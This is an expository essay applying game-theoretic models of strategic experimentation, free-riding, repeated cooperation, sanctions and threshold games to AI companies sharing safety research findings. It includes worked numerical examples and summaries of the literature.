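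The effect returns if a single success doesn't prove that the option is good. Keller and Rady let a bad option succeed occasionally too, and showed that in every Markov perfect equilibrium at least one player then searches at beliefs where a lone player would have stopped. The effect can be small, however. In an example from Hörner and colleagues, a success is worth 1.5, and a good option has one success a year on average while a bad option has one every five years. With a safe payoff of 1, a lone player stops when the believed probability that the option is good falls to 0.455. Five players who all behave alike stop at 0.450, although it would be efficient for them to continue to 0.270. They continue slightly longer than a lone player because a success just below 0.455 would raise the belief to about 0.80, and the others would then resume searching at full speed. The player who had the success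 could learn from their results, since there would still be a one-in-five chance that the option was bad.

Companies can also encourage each other to experiment when the only possible news is bad. In the exponential model, the only possible news is a success, so everyone becomes more pessimistic while waiting for one. If a company tries out a new safeguard and the only informative event would be a failure, each month without one makes everyone more confident. Hörner and Skrzypacz explain that a company may then start the trial at a level of confidence where it wouldn't if it were the only company, because the others would join after a few months without a failure. Once confidence is high enough for the others to start by themselves, the company has a reason to let them do it. In equilibrium, the group starts searching at a lower level of confidence than a lone company would, but still searches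 too little.

The encouragement effect also depends on impatience. Keller and Rady (2020), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, studied players who don't discount the future and who receive a trickle of free information from outside. They still free-ride, but the encouragement effect disappears, because a player who doesn't mind delay gains nothing by bringing the others' search forward.

### Strategies that depend on history

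In the equilibria above where a company's choice depends only on the belief, the companies can't respond to what a particular company has done. If one stops searching early, the others see it and carry on as before. Hörner and colleagues removed this restriction by letting players decide at short, regular intervals and base their choices on everything that has happened so far.

In the arrangement studied for most cases, everyone searches at full speed down to an agreed belief. If one player stops early, all the others stop too, unless the belief is very high. A random draw that everyone can see then determines when normal search resumes. At a belief where a lone player wouldn't search, the player who stopped has no reason to search alone, so stopping to save its own effort ends the whole group's search. In the example with four companies, just above a belief of 0.09, the fourth company would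 weigh the 0.73 a year it saves by stopping against the loss of four companies' search, each worth 0.18 a year to it. The group would compare the same amounts, so the company has a reason to continue until the belief reaches 0.09.

Whether the threat works depends on how news arrives. If results contain an informative, continuous, noisy component, as in Bolton and Harris's model, full efficiency is possible. Good news is likely in the next short interval, so a player that causes the others to stop loses something. Each piece of good news is also small, so the belief stays in the range where a lone player wouldn't search, and the others can carry out their threat to stop.

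If news comes only as separate successes, full efficiency is possible when one success at the efficient cutoff would leave the belief no higher than the lone player's cutoff. In the example with five players, a success would raise the belief from 0.270 to about 0.65, well above 0.455. The group therefore can't reach the efficient cutoff, but it can search at full speed until the belief falls to 0.399, instead of gradually searching less as the belief falls towards 0.450. Five players can't achieve full efficiency unless a bad option succeeds more than a fifth as often as a good one. Larger groups and more patient players can achieve it under a wider range of conditions.

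If one success is conclusive, as in the exponential model, strategies that depend on history don't make the group search longer. Suppose the four companies have agreed to search down to 0.09, and one of them skips the last week. By the time the other three notice, they have already done that week's search. If they had a success, everyone uses the new method and there is nothing to withhold. If they didn't, the search was over anyway. The company that skipped the week gave up only what its own search was worth to it, 0.18 a year, and saved 0.73. The agreement then unravels week by week, back to 0.20. Renault and colleagues find the same limit in their version with two players and public results. In every Nash equilibrium, the players give up after the same number of failed tests as a lone player would, and only the timing of the tests differs.

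History can still make the search faster. In the best equilibrium for the exponential model, all four companies search at practically full speed until 0.20:

| Arrangement | Belief at which search stops | Time until it stops if nobody succeeds | Chance of missing a good method | Payoff per company, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company alone | 0.20 | 17 months | 25% | 1.56 |
| Four, all slowing down alike | approaches 0.20 | never quite stops | 25% in the long run | 1.63 |
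| Four, taking turns as evenly as possible | 0.20 | 9 months | 25% | 1.66 |
| Four, best equilibrium using history | 0.20 | 4 months | 25% | 1.68 |
| Four, cooperating fully | 0.09 | 7 months | 10% | 1.72 |

The best equilibrium gives the companies about 70% of the gain from cooperating fully instead of working alone, compared with 40% when they all slow down. The earlier pessimism about speed therefore came largely from assuming that companies respond only to the belief. When news is noisy, the pessimism about stopping too early also came from that assumption. But when one success settles the question, companies stop too early even without the assumption.

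Safety research includes both kinds of search. Looking for an attack resembles the exponential model, because one working attack can prove that a vulnerability exists. The value of a training method more often shows up as small changes in noisy test scores, as in Bolton and Harris's model. Companies that watch one another should find this second kind of search easier to sustain.

They may not manage it, though. Hörner and colleagues' results hold only when players can react quickly enough, and a company that reviews its research plans every quarter may be too slow. Adding a small continuous component to the research results can also make a large difference in theory. In another of their examples, which differs from the five-player one mainly by adding such a component, players in the best equilibrium keep experimenting until their belief falls to the efficient level of 0.27. That depends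 on distinguishing a very small rise in the belief from a jump, which matters only when decisions are very frequent. Carrying out the threat would also mean abandoning research that everyone wants.

The experimental evidence also gives little support to the best equilibrium. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had people play a version of the exponential model. Their subjects free-rode, as the theory predicts, but they also switched often between the two options, and some kept searching alone as "lonely pioneers". Hörner and colleagues compare this behaviour to the turn-taking equilibria and say it remains unclear why the subjects didn't all search until a cutoff and then stop together.

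## What changes when effort or results are hidden

In the exponential bandit, every company sees how much the others search and what they find. Real companies usually see less. Results are private when, for example, a company knows that a rival has put a team on a training method but not whether the method works. Effort is hidden when partners share every success but can't tell how hard each of them is working. Quality is hidden when a company publishes a finding that the others can't easily distinguish from a mistake. Private results can make a group search too much, while a group with hidden effort searches too little. Hidden quality makes a finding less useful even after its producer has shared it.

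### Private results

In the main version of Renault and colleagues' two-player game, each player sees the other's choices but not its payoffs. As in the exponential bandit, one success shows that the risky option is worth using, so a player who succeeds keeps using it. A player who stops therefore reveals that its tests have failed. A player who continues may have succeeded, may still be testing, or may be hiding a failure.

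Suppose company A and then company B can test a new training method in each round. A test costs 1. If the method works, half of all tests succeed, and each success is worth 4, so a company that knows the method works gains an average of 1 per round. Payoffs count for half as much with each round of delay, so the gains from all later rounds are worth 1 today. A company's first success is therefore worth 5, which is 4 now plus 1 from later rounds. If a company believes the method works with probability *p*, a test brings in 5 × *p*/2 on average and costs 1, so a company on its own stops testing when *p* falls below 0.40.

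If the starting belief is 0.50, results are public and A's test fails, the belief falls to 0.33 and neither company tests again. They stop too early for their combined benefit, because a second test costs 1 and has an expected value of 1.07 to the pair, given that a success by B would be worth 5 to B and about 1.4 to A.

If results are private, B sees that A has run a test but not that it failed, so B's belief stays at 0.50. B then runs a test rather than waiting a round to see whether A carries on, because a test is immediately worth the effort on average and raises from 25% to 37.5% the chance that B will know by the next round that the method works. The pair therefore runs the second test, which it would have skipped with public results.

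The same ignorance can also lead to wasted testing. With a starting belief of 0.45, one failure makes further testing not worthwhile even for the pair as a whole, but B doesn't know about the failure and still expects a small gain from testing.

| Starting belief | Tests if results are public | Best number for the pair | Tests if results are private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

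(The numbers of tests are for a method that doesn't work. The private case is an equilibrium that Renault and colleagues construct.)

A company can also hide a failure deliberately. Suppose the starting belief is 0.56, and B expects A to stop if its first test fails and continue if it succeeds. If the test fails, A's belief falls to 0.389, and a second test would lose A 0.028 on average if it were alone. But if A runs a second test, B will conclude that the first one succeeded and will start testing. There is a 9.7% chance that A's second test fails and B's succeeds. That outcome is worth 0.5 to A, so it adds 0.049 on average, and A gains 0.021 overall by testing again. So there can't be a pure equilibrium (one without random choices) in which the search ends after a single failed test.

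The encouragement cutoff, as Renault and colleagues call it, is the belief at which this pretence stops being worthwhile. Here it is 0.38, compared with 0.40 for a company that influences nobody. In Bolton and Harris's encouragement effect, a company has to produce good news to make others search later, but here the other company only has to suspect that good news exists.

The companies can't keep up the pretence forever. If both continued whatever they found, neither could learn anything from the other's decision to continue. Each would then learn only from its own failures and would eventually give up. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026) show in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* that if the option is bad, the number of tests is finite and at least as high as with public results.

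They also show that in pure equilibria that do not depend on implausible beliefs, the number of tests is at least the social optimum minus two and at most twice the optimum. The upper limit holds because each company at least knows about its own failures and stops testing once its belief is below the encouragement cutoff, which is close to the cutoff that is best for the pair. So neither company runs more tests alone than the pair should run in total, although the two together may run twice as many. Some settings have no pure equilibrium of this kind, and if companies choose at random, the search may end before the belief reaches the encouragement cutoff.

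Delaying disclosure can serve a similar purpose. Two companies could each agree to test for a fixed number of rounds and reveal their results only at the end, through their decisions to continue or stop. Each would have a reason to finish its share because it would then learn the results of all the other's tests. In Renault and colleagues' version, this arrangement can produce more than twice the optimal number of tests, but it depends on an odd threat that if one company stops early, the other must use the method forever, as though stopping were a sign of success. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015) let the players talk freely instead. A player who has had a success has no reason to lie about it, so the remaining choice is how long to postpone honest reports. If the chance of success per test isn't too high, the players can reach the social optimum.

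### Hidden effort

In *Collaborating*, Bonatti and Hörner (2011) studied the reverse case, in which partners can't see one another's effort but learn of a success immediately. The partners work on a common project, and a success ends it and benefits everyone equally, but each alone bears the burden of its own effort. Bonatti and Hörner found that the partners do less work and also put it off. Their effort declines over time but never stops, and the expected delay increases with the number of partners.

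The procrastination comes from a choice between working now and working slightly later. Suppose four companies are looking for a remedy worth 2 to each. A year of a team's work costs 1, and if a remedy exists, a team finds it at a rate of once a year. The companies discount future payoffs at a rate of 1. If they believe a remedy exists with probability *p*, a year of work brings a company an expected gain of 2*p*, so a company on its own would work full-time until *p* fell to 0.50. A remedy is worth 8 to the four together, so they should continue until *p* falls to 0.125.

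If a company works now instead of later, it gets its net gain sooner, and the time saved is worth 2*p* − 1. If it waits, another company may find the remedy first and save it the cost of 1. The chance of that is *p* times the amount of work the others are doing. The company is indifferent when

2*p* − 1 = *p* × (others' work).

At a belief of 0.80, the other three companies must together do 0.75 team-years of work a year, so each of the four spends a quarter of its time on the search. Together they do the work of one full-time team. With two companies, each would spend three quarters of its time on the search, and together they would do the work of one and a half teams. As the belief falls towards 0.50, every company's effort falls towards zero.

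Hörner and Skrzypacz explain that making effort visible worsens free-riding if the companies respond only to the current belief. Suppose A does nothing for a month. If the others can see this, they know that less search has failed than they expected, so they remain more optimistic and work harder later, and A gets more help because it shirked. If A's effort is hidden, the others count its idle month as another month of failed search, so they become more pessimistic and cut back.

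The difference is large in the example. With visible effort, a calculation like the one for the exponential bandit puts the others' work at 2*p* − 1 − (1 − *p*) ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is lower at every belief above 0.50:

| Belief that a remedy exists | Time each company spends searching, effort hidden | Time each company spends searching, effort visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 25% | 11% |
| 0.70 | 19% | 5% |
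| 0.60 | 11% | 1% |

Visibility has advantages that this comparison leaves out. Hörner, Klein and Rady's equilibria rely on the threat that everyone stops if one player stops, which requires that players can see who is working. The comparison also depends on all news being good. Bonatti and Hörner, in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, studied the case where the only news is bad, as in the earlier example of a safeguard trial. Visible effort then leads to better outcomes. If a company runs fewer trials than expected, the others become less confident in the safeguard and cut back too, which hurts the company that shirked. When effort is hidden, players start their trials at random times and end up with different beliefs about the safeguard.

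### Deadlines

Bonatti and Hörner's own remedy for procrastination is a deadline. In the example with four companies, suppose the project ends after eight weeks whether or not anyone has succeeded. A company can no longer put the work off to a later year, and the others have little time to do it instead. If the companies start with a belief of 0.80, all four have a reason to work full-time throughout. They do 0.61 team-years of work in those eight weeks, compared with 0.15 without a deadline.

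However, if nobody has succeeded by the deadline, the companies abandon the project at a belief of 0.68, when even a company on its own would want to continue. Each company's expected payoff therefore rises only from 0.568 to 0.572. A longer deadline would let them do more work, but they would start to wait for one another again. The companies must also believe that they will stop at the deadline, because expecting an extension would give them a reason to wait again. Even with a firm deadline, work may come late. *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines* (Külpmann, 2025) finds both free-riding and a "last-minute rush" when partners don't know how much effort a project needs.

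If partners can see neither each other's effort nor each other's successes, an approaching deadline can also lead them to keep successes quiet. *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) models two partners who can each contribute breakthroughs to a joint project, the first worth more than the second. Either can end the project at any time and collect its value, and both lose by waiting. When the deadline is far off, the partners work little, and one who succeeds ends the project at once. When it is close, an unsuccessful partner works as hard as possible, and a successful one keeps quiet because admitting the success would remove much of the other's reason to work. The project therefore either ends early or runs until the deadline.

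In this model, partners hide success, whereas in Renault and colleagues' they hide failure. The models differ in how one team's success affects the value of the other's work. When two teams are testing the same uncertain method, one team's success is evidence to the other that testing is worthwhile, so a team that wants the other to continue has a reason to look successful. When the partners know that the problem is solvable and need only one or two solutions, a success makes further work less valuable, so a team that wants the other to continue has a reason to look unsuccessful. A company that has found a remedy might therefore stay quiet and let its rivals keep looking for a better one.

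Campbell and colleagues found that, with the best deadline, the partners do better when their breakthroughs are private than when everyone can see them, because the extra effort is worth more than the delay. If the deadline is too short, however, they may do better with public breakthroughs.

Private results thus push effort above the social optimum, while free-riding keeps hidden effort below it. When effort is visible and results are private, a company's search influences what the others believe and do, which gives it another reason to search besides the value of its own results. When effort is hidden, a company's search influences nobody until it succeeds, so its only reward is its own share of a success. However, making effort visible doesn't necessarily raise it.

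### Copying from choices alone

*Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) suggests that a company that keeps its results private may still fail to stop free-riders if they can see what it does. The paper measures how much a free-rider gains in a bandit problem with any number of options. It uses regret, the difference between what a player would have earned by always choosing the best option and what it expects to earn from its actual choices.

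A lone searcher's regret must keep growing, because the searcher has to retry poor-looking options now and then in case their earlier results were bad luck. With a good strategy, the regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so a regret of 10 after a thousand rounds would become about 20 after a million. A free-rider that watches such a searcher can keep its total regret below a constant, however long the game lasts.

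If the free-rider sees the searcher's payoffs, it can use them to estimate the value of every option, and it needs to try only the options the searcher has tried too few times. If it sees only the searcher's choices, it can use Jung and colleagues' simplest rule, which is to choose whatever option the searcher has chosen most often so far. Suppose the best option yields 0.1 more per round than the next best. After a thousand rounds, the rule can pick the wrong option only if the searcher has chosen the best option in no more than half of them, and so has lost at least 50. A competent searcher is very unlikely to lose that much, and the probability falls fast enough over time that the free-rider's expected total number of mistakes is finite.

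The rule requires a searcher that reliably does well, and low average regret isn't enough. Jung and colleagues give the example of a searcher that very rarely spends a long period on the option that looks worst. Because this is so rare, the searcher's average regret still grows only logarithmically, but a free-rider that copies its most frequent choice can no longer keep its own regret constant. Many standard strategies meet the requirement, including upper confidence bound, which chooses the option with the highest plausible payoff given the results so far.

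Suppose a company tests five training methods, publishes nothing and then uses one of them for every new model. A rival that learns which method the company kept can adopt it without seeing the test results. To prevent this, the company would also have to hide which method it uses. It could instead mislead the rival by using a worse method most of the time, but it would then get worse results itself.

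Copying is harder when companies have different needs. If a rival avoids a method, the method may be bad for everyone, or it may suit other companies' models but not the rival's. Jung and colleagues show that the rival can behave identically in both cases, so a company that doesn't know the rival's needs can't tell from the rival's choices which is true. Even a company that knows those needs may not learn enough without seeing the payoffs. If either is hidden, a free-rider's regret can grow logarithmically, as a lone searcher's does. With full information, a free-rider can keep its regret constant if its own needs are a suitable combination of the others' needs and the others have tried every option often enough. Keeping results private therefore protects a company most when its rivals' models differ from its own.

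The searcher in this analysis also doesn't react to being watched. A real company might search less if it expected rivals to copy it, and the free-rider would then have less to copy.

### The cost of checking a finding

Most of these models assume that a success is genuine. In Campbell and colleagues' model, for example, a successful partner can prove its success. But a company that reads about a rival's finding often has to check it first, and that work makes the finding less valuable.

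In the earlier example of five companies, a company that did its own study spent 3 on a diagnosis worth 4. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival publishes a diagnosis that has a 70% chance of being correct, and that a company would lose 10 by acting on a wrong one. Acting on the rival's diagnosis without checking it has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2, which is worse than ignoring it.

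If the company can check the diagnosis reliably at a cost of *k*, it uses a correct one and does its own study if the diagnosis is wrong. Its expected payoff is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 − *k* = 3.1 − *k*, compared with 1 if it had never seen the report. The report is therefore worth

2.1 − *k*.

The 2.1 is the cost of the company's own study multiplied by the chance that the report makes the study unnecessary. If checking the report costs 0.1, the report is worth 2.0. If checking costs 1.5, the report is worth 0.6. If checking costs more than 2.1, the company does better to ignore the report and do its own study. Expensive checking reduces free-riding only by making companies repeat work that someone has already done.

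The reliability of reports matters as much as the cost of checking them. If only 10% of such reports were correct, each would save a company 0.3 on average, so even a check that cost 0.5 would not be worthwhile. A large number of plausible but careless reports from AI agents could lower reliability this much, and companies would then ignore the good reports along with the bad.

A company that publishes a finding can often make it cheaper for others to check. Suppose that spending 0.5 to release its code and test cases would cut the cost of a check from 1.5 to 0.3 for each of the other four companies. They would save 4.8 in total, but the publisher would get none of it. A company may therefore publish a finding without doing the work that would let others use it.

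## When repeated cooperation holds

In the six-player public goods game, nobody gives if the players meet only once. If they meet repeatedly, a player who keeps its money today may lose the others' contributions later. Whether this possible loss sustains giving depends on how much the players care about later rounds and how soon they notice that someone has stopped.

### How patient the players must be

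Suppose all six agree to give their 10 units in every round, and to stop for good once anyone keeps theirs. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of one unit received in the next round. A player who keeps giving gets 20 a round. A player who defects gets 26.67 once and 10 in every round after that. Averaged over the whole game, with later rounds counting for less, giving is at least as good when

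20 ≥ 26.67 × (1 − *d*) + 10 × *d*,

which means that *d* must be at least 0.40.

The same reasoning works for *N* players and a pot that the experimenter multiplies by *M*. For each unit it keeps back, a player gains 1 − *M*/*N* now and loses *M* − 1 in each later round. All the later rounds together are worth *d*/(1 − *d*) rounds today. Cooperation therefore holds if

1 − *M*/*N* ≤ (*M* − 1) × *d*/(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ (*N* − *M*) / (*M*(*N* − 1)).

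Choi and Huhh (2021), in *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game*, derive the same condition for players who don't discount the future, with *d* as the probability that there will be another round. A real company's *d* depends on both discounting and the chance of another round. If it values next year's findings at 80% of this year's and sees a 50% chance that the arrangement will still exist by then, its *d* is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If everyone knows which round is the last, cooperation unravels from that round back to the first, much as the companies' agreement to keep searching did in the exponential bandit.

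Group size has little effect in this formula. With a multiplier of 2, three players need a *d* of 0.25, six need 0.40 and sixty need 0.49. But the formula assumes that everyone sees at once when one player in sixty stops giving, and that the other 59 then give up their own gains to punish that player. Both assumptions become less plausible as the group grows, so the result need not contradict Hume's remark that a thousand neighbours can't agree to drain a meadow. Meeting the condition also means only that cooperation can last once it exists, since a group in which nobody gives is still in equilibrium.

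### Slow detection and mistakes

If the others notice a defection only after *L* rounds, the defector collects 26.67 in each of those rounds before its payoff drops to 10. The condition becomes

20 ≥ 26.67 × (1 − *d*^*L*) + 10 × *d*^*L*,

so it is now *d* to the power *L* that has to reach 0.40.

| Rounds before the others notice | Lowest *d* at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
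| 3 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 0.93 |

Whether cooperation holds depends on how long the others take to notice a defection, regardless of how many rounds pass in that time. The companies in the earlier bandit example discounted at a rate of 1 a year, so a payoff eleven months away was worth about 40% of the same payoff today. With the payoffs of the six-player game, these companies could sustain cooperation only if they noticed a defection within eleven months. Meeting monthly instead of quarterly would help only if they noticed defections sooner as a result.

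Cheating often becomes apparent only gradually. Suppose a company has agreed to put about half of its safety projects into shared problems. One quarter without a shared project proves little, but six in a row are suspicious. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who agree to randomise between actions in fixed proportions but see only the resulting actions. They repeatedly test one another's behaviour statistically and stop cooperating for good when the evidence of cheating is strong enough. The patience condition has the same form as before, with the expected time to detection in place of *L*, but false alarms make it stricter. By the paper's formula, a 5% chance of ever punishing an innocent group would raise the threshold in the six-player game from 0.40 to 0.46. With an expected delay of three rounds, *d* would then have to be at least 0.77.

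Demanding stronger evidence of cheating reduces false alarms but delays detection. Capitaine and colleagues offer two tests. The first limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole game, but it covers only players who cheat in the same way in every round, so it might miss a company that shares everything except its most embarrassing findings. The second examines play in fixed blocks and covers any pattern of cheating, but it has no overall limit on false alarms.

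Honest mistakes also end cooperation under a grim trigger, and here a large group does much worse than a small one. With *n* players who each accidentally fail to give with probability ε, Choi and Huhh put the expected length of cooperation at 1/(1 − (1 − ε)^*n* × *d*) rounds. If *d* is 0.90 and nobody makes a mistake, cooperation is expected to last ten rounds. If each player has a 2% chance of a mistake, it falls to about five rounds for six players and 1.4 for sixty.

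If players tolerate one missing contribution, one of them can keep its money in every round and earn 26.67 while the other five earn 16.67. Choi and Huhh show that, without mistakes, tolerant strategies are unstable for this reason. Strict strategies are vulnerable too. While nobody defects, tolerant players behave exactly like strict ones, so they can become common by chance, and free-riders then do well. If players sometimes make mistakes and the game is likely enough to continue, both kinds of group can resist invaders. Strict players stop giving immediately after a mistake, while a tolerant player among them gives alone for another round and earns less. In a tolerant group, a free-rider already takes up the one missing contribution allowed, so the next mistake ends cooperation for the free-rider too.

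More forgiving responses generally require players to be more patient. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) covers "generous" strategies, in which a player bears more than its share of the loss whenever cooperation is incomplete. In the six-player game, these can be an equilibrium only if *d* is at least 0.77.

### Sanctions and who pays for them

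A grim trigger punishes the whole group for one member's defection, as does the threat that supports the best equilibria in bandit games. The alternative is to punish only the free-rider. Suppose that after each round, each player can fine a defector 2 units by giving up 0.50 of its own. The defector gains 6.67 from defecting but loses 10 in fines if all five other players fine it.

A player who gives but never fines anyone saves 0.50 whenever somebody defects. If two of the five do this, the remaining fines add up to 6 and defecting is profitable again. This is the second-order free-rider problem. Salahshour (2020) points out in *The evolution of punishing institutions* that punishment is itself altruistic and runs into the problem it is supposed to solve. Sasaki and Uchida (2012) describe how this develops in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*. While everyone gives, punishers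 and non-punishers earn the same. Whenever a few defectors appear, only the punishers pay to get rid of them, so punishers gradually become rarer until defectors can take over.

Punishing people who don't punish free-riders raises the same problem again, because someone has to do that punishing too. Punishers also risk retaliation, which *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) gives as a reason why people leave punishing to others. One solution is for everyone to pay in advance into a fund that does the punishing, which shows who hasn't paid even when there is nobody to punish. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) finds that such a fund lasts only if it also punishes non-payers, and heavily enough to stop them from prevailing. For AI companies, such a fund would be closer to a compulsory levy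 than to a voluntary association.

Sanctions also have to fall on the right company. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) studies firms that have agreed to tell one another about security breaches. An outside monitor publishes a rating of whether each firm disclosed everything. In the paper's two-firm example, when the monitor rates one firm as concealing and the other as disclosing, the first loses future payoffs and the second gains them. For instance, the first might have to disclose for a while without getting anything in return. With equal weight on the two firms, the transfer must equal the cost of disclosing divided by the difference between two rates: how often the monitor catches a firm that conceals, and how often it wrongly accuses one that doesn't. The transfer is 1.25 times the cost of disclosing if these rates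 are 90% and 10%, and five times the cost if they are 60% and 40%.

A wrong accusation only transfers value from one firm to the other, while a grim trigger destroys it. Naghizadeh and Liu show that sufficiently patient firms can come close to full disclosure with imperfect ratings, or even without a monitor if they can share their suspicions with one another. Their general result doesn't include a threshold for how patient the firms must be. If a monitor could barely tell concealment from honesty, the transfers needed would exceed any plausible value of future cooperation.

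### Exclusion

Contributors can also exclude free-riders, which turns the public good into a club good. In the six-player game, if five players give, the pot of 100 comes to 16.67 each when all six share it and 20 each when only the contributors do. Excluding the free-rider therefore benefits a contributor immediately if it costs them less than 3.33.

Sasaki and Uchida show that exclusion avoids much of the second-order problem. A single excluder protects the whole group, so few are needed. By their formula, defecting is no longer profitable in randomly formed groups of six once about 10% of the contributors are excluders. Exclusion can even start among free-riders. A lone excluder gives 10 and takes the whole 20 from the pot, so it does better than the others if shutting out each of them costs less than 2. *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations*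 (2017) finds exclusion more effective than punishment when the two cost the same.

These results depend on finding free-riders with little effort. Sasaki and Uchida point out that if monitoring lowers excluders' payoffs, contributors who don't monitor do better than excluders, and cooperation based on exclusion is no longer stable. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) finds that timely exclusion can favour cooperation.

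Exclusion is harder to use as a threat with safety findings than in these models. Because findings are nonrival, shutting one company out brings no immediate gain like the 3.33 above, and the only reason to do it is to influence what the company does later. Every member also has to refuse to share, since one that passes the finding on undoes the exclusion. If the finding is a remedy for a dangerous failure, the excluded company may release a model without it and harm people outside the dispute, including the excluders' own customers. The threat is more believable for findings that mainly save their user money, such as a cheaper way to run a safety test.

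### Matched exchange, prizes and rotas

In matched exchange, a company discloses a finding only in return for another. Suppose receiving a finding adds 3 to a company's payoff and disclosing one subtracts 1. A company that takes without giving saves 1 now but loses the net gain of 2 in every later round, so the exchange holds if *d* is at least one third. Two companies can limit their risk by trading findings in small pieces, and neither has to monitor the rest of the industry.

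Two companies can swap findings directly only when both have something to trade at the same time. If each has a 20% chance of a finding in any month, only one finding in five can be matched with one from the other company that month. They could keep track of what each owes and settle later, but then they would again need to trust each other. A company also can't judge a finding before seeing it, and once it has seen the finding, it can pass it on to others who gave nothing.

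In the six-player game, a reward of 6.67 for anyone who gives 10 removes the gain from keeping the 10. When all six give, this costs 40 a round, which somebody has to fund. Rewards are expensive when most people contribute, and fines are expensive to impose when most people don't, so it makes sense to start with rewards and move to fines. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (2015) finds this sequence in a model of large populations, where a matching fund for contributors allows a punishment fund to emerge, after which the matching fund disappears.

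A fixed rota of producers suits work that only one company needs to do at a time. Suppose the five companies face a new failure every quarter, and a diagnosis is again worth 4 to each. If it costs 3, as before, it is worth doing alone, so the rota only has to settle which company does it. If it costs 6, the company on duty loses 2 and needs another reason to do the work. If a missed turn ends the arrangement, the company compares the 2 it loses now with the 4 it will get in each of the next four quarters, and takes its turn if *d* is at least 0.34.

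The companies could instead split every study equally, at a cost of 1.20 each. If each fifth of the work produces a fifth of the value, the formula for the public goods game gives a minimum *d* of only 0.13, because no company faces a large bill. But skimping on a fifth of a study may not be as obvious as missing a turn. If the others need two quarters to notice, the minimum rises to 0.35, slightly more than the rota requires. The rota therefore works best where individual effort is hard to see. However, it doesn't stop a company from using its turn for a token study, and the turn may fall to a company badly placed to study that failure.

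### When a minimum number must contribute

In a threshold public goods game, unlike the cases so far, contributions produce nothing unless enough players make them. An agreed format for incident reports, for example, may be useless until most companies adopt it. *Exerting Control in Repeated Social Dilemmas with Thresholds* (2021) uses a version in which the experimenter multiplies and shares out the pot only if the number of contributors reaches the threshold. Otherwise, the contributors lose what they put in.

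Applied to the six players with 10 units each, this rule creates equilibria with giving even in a single round:

| Contributors needed | Players who give in the equilibrium with giving | Payoff to each giver | Payoff to each free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 13.33 | 23.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 16.67 | 26.67 |
| 6 | 6 | 20.00 | (none) |

With a threshold of four, each of the four givers knows that if it withheld its contribution, the pot would fail and the giver would have only 10. Nobody giving is also an equilibrium, because a lone contribution is wasted. The problem is now partly one of coordination.

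When all six players must give, none can gain by free-riding, and the only reason to keep the money is doubt that the others will give. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A player who gives gets 20 if all the others give and nothing otherwise, while a player who keeps the money is certain of 10. A player should therefore give only if it thinks the chance that all five others will give is above 50%. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to give, each has to be at least 87% likely to do so.

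With a threshold of four, confidence in the others isn't enough to get players to give. If each of the others gives with the same probability, keeping the money pays better on average, whatever that probability is, because too few or too many are likely to give. Four players will give only if they know that they are the four, so the group needs to assign roles. If the game repeats, it can rotate which two players keep their money, so that everyone averages 16.67 a round.

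### A model of researchers who follow norms

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) use a threshold model to study when researchers would follow ethical guidelines for AI research, even though these guidelines generally lacked any means of enforcement. A survey had counted 84 documents setting out such principles.

The model simulates 100 researchers, who work in randomly formed groups of up to 20. Each starts with an endowment of 1 and either follows a norm, at a cost of *c*, or ignores it. If enough members of a group follow the norm, the group is safe. Otherwise, every member loses a fraction *m* of the endowment with perceived probability *r*. Researchers then compare themselves with others at random and tend to copy those who did better, though they sometimes experiment at random. Nobody remembers who did what, so the model has none of the threats described above.

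Following the norm pays only when a researcher's own choice decides whether the group reaches the threshold. The chance of that has to exceed *c*/(*rm*). Suppose following the norm costs 0.10 and failure is expected to cost 0.50, so the chance has to exceed 20%:

| Group size | Followers needed | Share of other researchers following at which it pays to follow |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 8% to 69% |
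| 10 | 5 | 33% to 56% |
| 10 | 9 | 73% to 97% |
| 20 | 10 | never |

Below the lower figure, the group will probably fail anyway, so the norm dies out. Above the upper figure, the group will probably succeed anyway, so some researchers stop following the norm. The population can therefore settle near the upper figure, with followers and free-riders side by side. One person is less likely to be decisive in a larger group, and in a group of 20 the chance of being decisive never reaches 20%.

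With a higher threshold, the norm needs many more followers before it can spread, 73% instead of 33% in groups of ten, but more people follow it if it does spread. In LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations, the difficulty of getting the norm to spread usually outweighs the gain in followers. When thresholds are high, a mixed population can be stable but so hard to reach and maintain that it almost never occurs. They conclude that norms should require little sacrifice, that agreements should start in small voluntary groups such as individual labs, and that combining many demands in one document may cause all of them to fail.

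They also say that smaller groups favour cooperation for all values of the other parameters. This is generally true, but there are exceptions because the number of followers needed has to be a whole number. Suppose half the group must follow and 90% of researchers do. In a group of two, a researcher is decisive only if the partner doesn't follow, and the chance of that is 10%. A group of three needs two followers, so a researcher is decisive only if exactly one of the other two follows, and the chance of that is 18%.

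LaCroix and Mohseni's suggestion that overstating the risk may do less harm than understating it is more doubtful. In the model, only the perceived risk matters, and it never changes, so exaggeration always helps. Real researchers would probably believe the next warning less if the last one turned out to be wrong. LaCroix and Mohseni describe their results as tentative hypotheses, and they assume that anyone who agrees to follow a norm does so.

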